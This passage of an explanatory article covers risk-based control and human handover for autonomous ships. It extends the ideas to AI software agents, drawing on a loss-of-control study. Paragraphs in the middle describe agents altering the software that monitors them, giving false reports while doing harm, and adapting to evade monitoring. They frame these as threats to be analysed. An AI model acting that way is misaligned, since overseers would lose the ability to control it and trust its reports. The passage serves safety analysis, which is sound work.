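The safeguard still depends on its measurements, so if the measured position is wrong, it will enforce the wrong distance. Hobbs and colleagues include the loss of satellite positioning, communication and sensing in their list of 14 common causes. On a ship, a safeguard that used the camera classifier to locate small boats would inherit the classifier's errors, even if engineers had thoroughly verified the safeguard's mathematics. A safeguard helps most when its information does not share the weaknesses of the network it supervises.

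The flight test would have two safeguards besides this one. A second monitor would switch off the experimental system if the aircraft exceeded limits on variables such as airspeed or roll, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. The flights would take place in daylight and good weather, with no nearby traffic except perhaps a camera plane, while the lead aircraft flew planned manoeuvres. Much of the safety case depends on these restrictions, and a merchant ship could not exclude fog and fishing boats in the same way. The analysis produces requirements for a test but no evidence about accident rates.

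According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the Dagstuhl participants also saw more promise in safeguards than in analysing the networks themselves. They thought engineers could use formal methods, which describe a system mathematically, to prove properties of monitors and safety wrappers, but that this was unlikely to become feasible for neural networks. One reason is that engineers write requirements in terms of objects such as pedestrians, while the network processes pixels, and nobody has a general way to translate between them. Verifying decisions in situations that designers did not foresee also remained unsolved.

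Utne's method could adjust the limits as conditions change, which the flight test does not do. A risk model might increase the minimum distance when position data become noisy, much as the optimiser in the drone trials changed the safety distance during flight. The designers would then need probabilities again to decide how much distance to add for a given amount of noise. They would also have to check that the network still performs well under limits that were not used in training. The flight plan includes a related check, which tests networks trained with the safeguard separately from those trained without it.

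### A general-purpose AI agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic company that develops advanced AI and uses its own agent to write code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. Their control diagram shows a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent all acting on the company's code.

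One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones cover. Restricting the model is the same kind of response as lowering a drone's maximum speed when the risk rises.

The mismatch can appear as soon as the company upgrades the agent to a new model, if its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. The team may also stop a harmful agent too late because the warning came late or the decision took too long. STPA suits the problem because neither case requires any part of the system to break.

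The Bayesian network transfers less well. Carlucci and colleagues considered modelling the risk of loss of control quantitatively and rejected the approach. There is no established way to divide the path to a catastrophe into steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of a model's tendency to cause one. Expert judgement cannot fill these gaps as it did for subsea repairs, because nobody has experience of a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

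A developer could still use hazardous event probability, which leaves out the final harm. One possible measure is the share of an agent's sessions in which it finishes a consequential action before anyone could have intervened. Carlucci and colleagues recommend giving auditors figures on monitoring coverage, the delay between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions, and the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity. These are plausible risk influencing factors because a company can measure them continuously. It is unknown how much each one raises the risk, and the study does not combine them in a model.

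The study is also a demonstration, not an assessment of any particular company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice. They used a language model to generate candidate scenarios and acknowledge that other analysts might produce a different set. They did not rank the hazards because they had no operational data on frequency or severity.

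Analysing the ship's guidance system is also easier than analysing an agent with no fixed job. The guidance system has four responsibilities, such as updating the route and configuring the sensors, and analysts can work through the unsafe commands each could produce. An agent that can write and run programs has no such short list, and its hazards depend on tasks users have not yet thought of. An agent with write access to a company's systems may also be able to alter the software that monitors it.

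This is a deeper problem than a poor sensor. Fog can hide a boat from a camera, but it occurs regardless of what the system is doing. An agent may be most likely to give a false report when it is doing something harmful, so an error rate from ordinary sessions could be badly misleading. Carlucci and colleagues recognise a related limit in functional resonance analysis, another of their methods, which examines how ordinary variations in work can combine into an accident. It assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, and an agent that adapted to evade monitoring would violate this assumption.

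Developers can still use part of the method if they limit the agent's tasks and permissions. If an agent can read one code repository and propose changes to it, but cannot deploy them, use the internet or alter the logs, analysts can list its possible actions and examine each with STPA. The monitoring data also come from a system that the agent cannot edit. The flight test is limited in a similar way, because it excludes darkness, bad weather and other traffic. A company could also tighten the limits during operation, for example by blocking changes to security software whenever the monitoring falls more than five minutes behind. It could set this rule without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but someone would still have to judge whether five minutes is short enough.

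Such limits make the agent less useful, since people want general-purpose agents for the variety of tasks they can do. They also restrict the agent's direct actions more effectively than the consequences. Flawed code that the agent was allowed to write may later run with much wider permissions. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which the agent's code and tests accumulate until the company judges the next changes against them. Exceptions to the limits can also accumulate, each for a sensible reason. The researchers examined published safety frameworks and laws and found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned that job internally, but outsiders cannot check.

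## When should control pass between the machine and a human supervisor?

Whoever reduces a machine's autonomy needs the authority and the information to do it, and on a ship the decision can come up several times in one voyage. Utne and colleagues distinguish two "risk control modes", which they call equally important. In one, the human operator and their organisation supervise the system and control its risk. In the other, called supervisory risk control, the system does this itself. A ship may switch between the modes depending on the context, the phase of the operation and the level of autonomy.

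### What the levels mean in practice

The four levels differ in what the supervisor must do before the machine acts. At level 1, the supervisor gives the commands. At level 2, management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. At level 3, management by exception, it goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. At level 4, it acts without consulting the supervisor.

The boundaries between levels of autonomy are imprecise. In the 2020 case study, a guidance system that plans its own route drops from level 4 to level 3 if the supervisor has to approve the route, although waiting for approval seems closer to management by consent. One ship can also run different functions at different levels.

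How the ship responds to a supervisor's silence matters more for safety. Under management by consent, the ship takes no new action until the supervisor approves, whereas under management by exception it carries on unless the supervisor objects. If the satellite link fails, silence no longer indicates whether the supervisor agrees. A ship that needs consent may then drift towards a rock while it waits for an answer, and one managed by exception may proceed with nobody able to object. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the ship does without a link, whatever its level of autonomy.

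Changing the level of autonomy during operation, called dynamic autonomy, adds hazards. Yang, Utne and colleagues (2020), in *A systems-theoretic approach to hazard identification of marine systems with dynamic autonomy*, find that current risk analysis methods do not sufficiently consider dynamic autonomy. They extend STPA to cover unsafe transitions between levels and illustrate the extended method on a remotely operated underwater vehicle with four operating modes.

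STPA's categories of unsafe control action fit a handover well. A ship can fail to hand over control when it should, hand it over too late, or hand it to someone who isn't ready. The operator can also give control back before the danger has passed, or believe the ship is still steering itself when it isn't.

### From a risk estimate to a change of control

Utne and colleagues suggest that online risk models could help select the right level of autonomy for current conditions. They do not specify when a ship should switch levels, but their framework contains most of the steps in a plausible sequence for doing so.

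Suppose a ship is heading for a fog bank and its risk model predicts danger. The ship first sends the operator a warning, which needs only a one-way link. An operator who misses it loses some time but no protection. If the risk keeps rising, the ship proposes a lower speed or a new route and requests approval. This requires a two-way link, an operator who can compare the options, and a deadline after which the ship stops waiting.

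To take over, the operator has to know where the ship is, what surrounds it, what condition it is in and what it was about to do. The ship should keep control until the operator confirms the takeover, because otherwise there may be a time when neither is steering.

If no confirmation comes, the ship needs a fallback. In the 2020 case study, the fallbacks are to manoeuvre around the closest waypoint or to hold position using the thrusters, and the remote operator initiates them in an emergency. A ship that has lost its link to the operator would have to start one itself. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) covers both getting a remote operator into the loop quickly and bridging short losses of communication.

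A simple calculation shows whether there is time to ask. Let d be the distance to the edge of the safety zone around an obstacle, m the distance at which the ship must start turning to stay outside it, v the ship's speed and c the delay in the link. The operator then has

(d − m)/v − c

seconds to respond. Take a ship moving at 5 metres per second, about ten knots, that must start its turn 250 metres from the zone, with a link delay of 5 seconds. If it detects the obstacle at 600 metres, the operator has 65 seconds. If fog delays detection until 300 metres, the operator has 5 seconds, and the ship should turn without asking. Halving the speed before entering the fog would have raised this to 15 seconds, even if the slower ship needed just as much room to turn.

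How many seconds a person needs to take over is less certain. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites studies that suggest around 20 seconds or more, but those studies assume the person is already in the control room. Some designs keep a reduced crew on board with no duty to monitor the ship, and that crew would presumably need longer. Ships also respond slowly to commands, as participants in the 2024 Kraków workshop noted, so a correct decision can still come too late.

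A fallback can also be dangerous. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes an automatic engine shutdown in a gale that nearly put a ship aground. The shutdown protected the engine when keeping propulsion mattered more. Other fallbacks can't always be used, since holding position requires working thrusters and circling a waypoint requires open water. A ship would have to keep checking which fallbacks are still available, and hand over control or turn back before it loses the last one.

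### High risk is not enough reason to hand over

A person who takes control when the risk passes some limit may do worse than the machine. In the earlier worked example, the probability of an unsafe route update in fog and heavy traffic was 5%. Suppose an operator who has followed the ship for ten minutes would make an unsafe choice 2% of the time in those conditions, and one who has just looked up from another ship would do so 10% of the time. Handing over control would cut the risk by more than half with the first operator and double it with the second.

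A controller that decides on handovers therefore needs an estimate of the operator's readiness as well as the ship's risk. In *High reliability management and control operator risks in autonomous marine systems*, Utne, Schjølberg and Roe (2019) analysed the real-time risks that follow from different levels of autonomy, using an established framework for assessing how operators of complex infrastructure perform. In 2024, Utne published an article with Thomas Johansen on human-autonomy collaboration in supervisory risk control, and another with Tingting Cheng and others that analysed human errors using data from shore-control experiments.

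The most informative experiment for designers is a simulator study that Utne co-wrote. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 participants supervise simulated ships. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In the handover, the automation detected the event and passed control to the operator. In the takeover, the operator had to detect it. The researchers varied five factors:

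| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group excelled |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with less time |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

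Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so a study of this size is better at detecting the effect of each factor than at showing how they interact. It can't show, for example, whether decision support makes up for having three ships to watch. The handover also came before the takeover for every participant, so practice may explain some of the difference between them. Half an hour of monitoring is short compared with a working shift, so the small effect of boredom is only mildly reassuring.

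The result for three vessels matters because operators are already moving toward supervising that many. The remote operations centre of the Norwegian company Massterly has supervised three ships at once for the first time, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The experiment suggests that a centre should count how many ships could need help at the same moment rather than rely on its average workload, because one fog bank can raise the risk for all three. It does not show that supervising three ships is unsafe, since a real centre can have better equipment and more staff.

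Brandsæter and Madsen tested how well supervisors judge whether to intervene, which management by exception depends on. Seven navigators each supervised an autonomous ship through eight simulated traffic scenarios based on real data from a Norwegian ferry crossing, for a total of 56 runs. They did well in simple traffic, where the system's decisions were easy to interpret. In more complex scenarios they became worse at intervening when, and only when, it was necessary, and results varied significantly between navigators. With only seven people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is a concern for any design that uses humans as the backup for hard cases, since those are when the ship is most likely to request human help.

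Early warning is the best remedy these results support. A ship that predicts a difficult passage twenty minutes ahead can alert an operator to give it full attention while the traffic is still simple.

### Should the operator see the machine's assessment?

Utne wants risk models to inform both people and control systems. In the 2024 interview with Norwegian SciTech News, she said the models can improve situational awareness, meaning the operator's understanding of what is happening and about to happen.

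Utne's example is the collision of the Norwegian frigate KNM *Helge Ingstad* with the tanker *TS Sola* near Bergen on 8 November 2018. The frigate had 137 people on board and was not transmitting the identification signal that ships use to report their positions. Neither the outgoing nor the incoming officer of the watch understood that *Sola* was a tanker. Staff at the Fedje traffic centre had forgotten to plot the frigate's course, and investigators found the centre's automatic plotting, warning and alarm functions inadequate. The collision tore a hole almost 50 metres long in the frigate and injured seven people. She believes that better decision support, on the bridge and at Fedje, could have made these misunderstandings and oversights less likely.

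This is plausible for Fedje, where software that plotted every radar contact would not have relied on anyone remembering to do so. It is less clear for the bridge, because the officer of the watch did receive a warning. *Sola* radioed the frigate and asked it to change course, but the officer did not realise that the tanker was moving, and might have misunderstood another alarm in the same way. A display that showed *Sola* as a moving tanker on a collision course would have corrected that mistake if the officer had looked at it and believed it.

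Utne concedes that AI and autonomous systems alone are not adequate risk reduction measures, that they help only if people use them and find them user-friendly, and that balancing manual and autonomous control is demanding. Nobody has rerun the accident with such a system, so her argument is a judgement about what might have helped.

The form of the information also matters. Kristensen and colleagues point out that when a system makes its own risk-aware decisions, the risk model's output has to be directly useful to the control system. A controller can act on a probability of 0.022, but an operator would get more from reading that visibility is poor, that the traffic is unknown and that a radar sweep would identify it. A Bayesian network is well suited to providing this kind of explanation because its nodes already have names that a navigator understands. The benefit of decision support in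 Veitch's experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a risk estimate is the best thing to display.

### Reliance and fading skills

Better support may also make people depend on it. Morozov and colleagues report that workshop participants worried that high levels of automation lead to over-reliance, and that operators who no longer do routine tasks lose proficiency and attention. Participants expected delayed responses and reduced situational awareness to make this worse in remote operation. They proposed training, interfaces that keep operators engaged, and explainable AI, which shows users the reasons for a system's decisions. An explanation can correct misplaced trust, but a fluent one could also increase it, and the workshop did not test experimentally which happens more often.

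Seafarers have the same worry. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of NTNU analysed open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships, according to *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* in Norwegian SciTech News. They identified 12 safety topics, including the need for human override, backup systems and enough crew for emergencies. Aalberg was surprised that many respondents worried most about their own skills. One wrote that crews were becoming lazy "because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything".

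These are opinions from people whose jobs automation may change, and they don't measure how fast skills decline. But these people would have to take over, and they describe a problem that short simulator sessions cannot detect. A captain who has watched a ferry dock itself for two years may respond to an alarm within seconds and still dock badly in a storm. Regular manual practice would help, but it means sailing with less automation than the ship could use. Norway's road authority has required minimal human intervention for the autonomous ferries planned for the Lavik–Oppedal crossing from autumn 2026.

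### When an AI agent asks for approval

The question of control also arises with software agents. An agent that shows the user each command and waits for approval works under management by consent, while one that runs freely as the user watches and can stop it works under management by exception. This comparison is an inference from the ship research, because Utne's group did not design its methods for software agents.

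Setting autonomy by current risk also suits software agents. An agent could edit files in a test folder without asking, request approval before changing a live database, and lose its write access when monitoring fails. Its level of autonomy would then depend on the action and the conditions rather than on a permission the user granted once at the start. This would also be a way to apply the constraint that safeguards must match an agent's autonomy, which comes from the loss-of-control study by Carlucci and colleagues.

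Management by consent is safer for many agent tasks than for navigation. A ship keeps moving while it waits for a supervisor's answer, but an agent can usually hold an unsent email until morning with no consequence except delay.

Requiring a person to approve every action can create more requests than one person can review. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review. Checking one hour of the agent's work then takes five hours. If the person reviews only the 2% of actions rated riskiest, that falls to 12 actions and six minutes, but safety then depends on the harmful actions being among those 12. A filter that scores actions one at a time could also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. For example, reading a customer file and posting to a public website may each look harmless, but together they could leak the customer's data.

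Management by exception avoids the queue but leaves the user with the task that Brandsæter and Madsen's navigators found hard in complex traffic. The agent may also finish a harmful action before the user has read what it is doing, in which case a stop button can only prevent the next one. A ship's supervisor may be able to check the radar, but a person approving an agent's action often sees little beyond the agent's own description of it. The approval request should at least show the exact command and what it would change.

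The idea of a defined fallback applies only partly to AI agents. Stopping an agent and revoking its access, the obvious fallback, can do harm if the agent is halfway through moving a database. The records may end up in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, much as the engine shutdown made matters worse in the gale. Developers can often create a safe state in advance by taking a backup or by grouping changes so that they all take effect or none do. They cannot do this for a payment to a fraudster or the publication of a private document, so someone with enough time to refuse must approve such actions beforehand.
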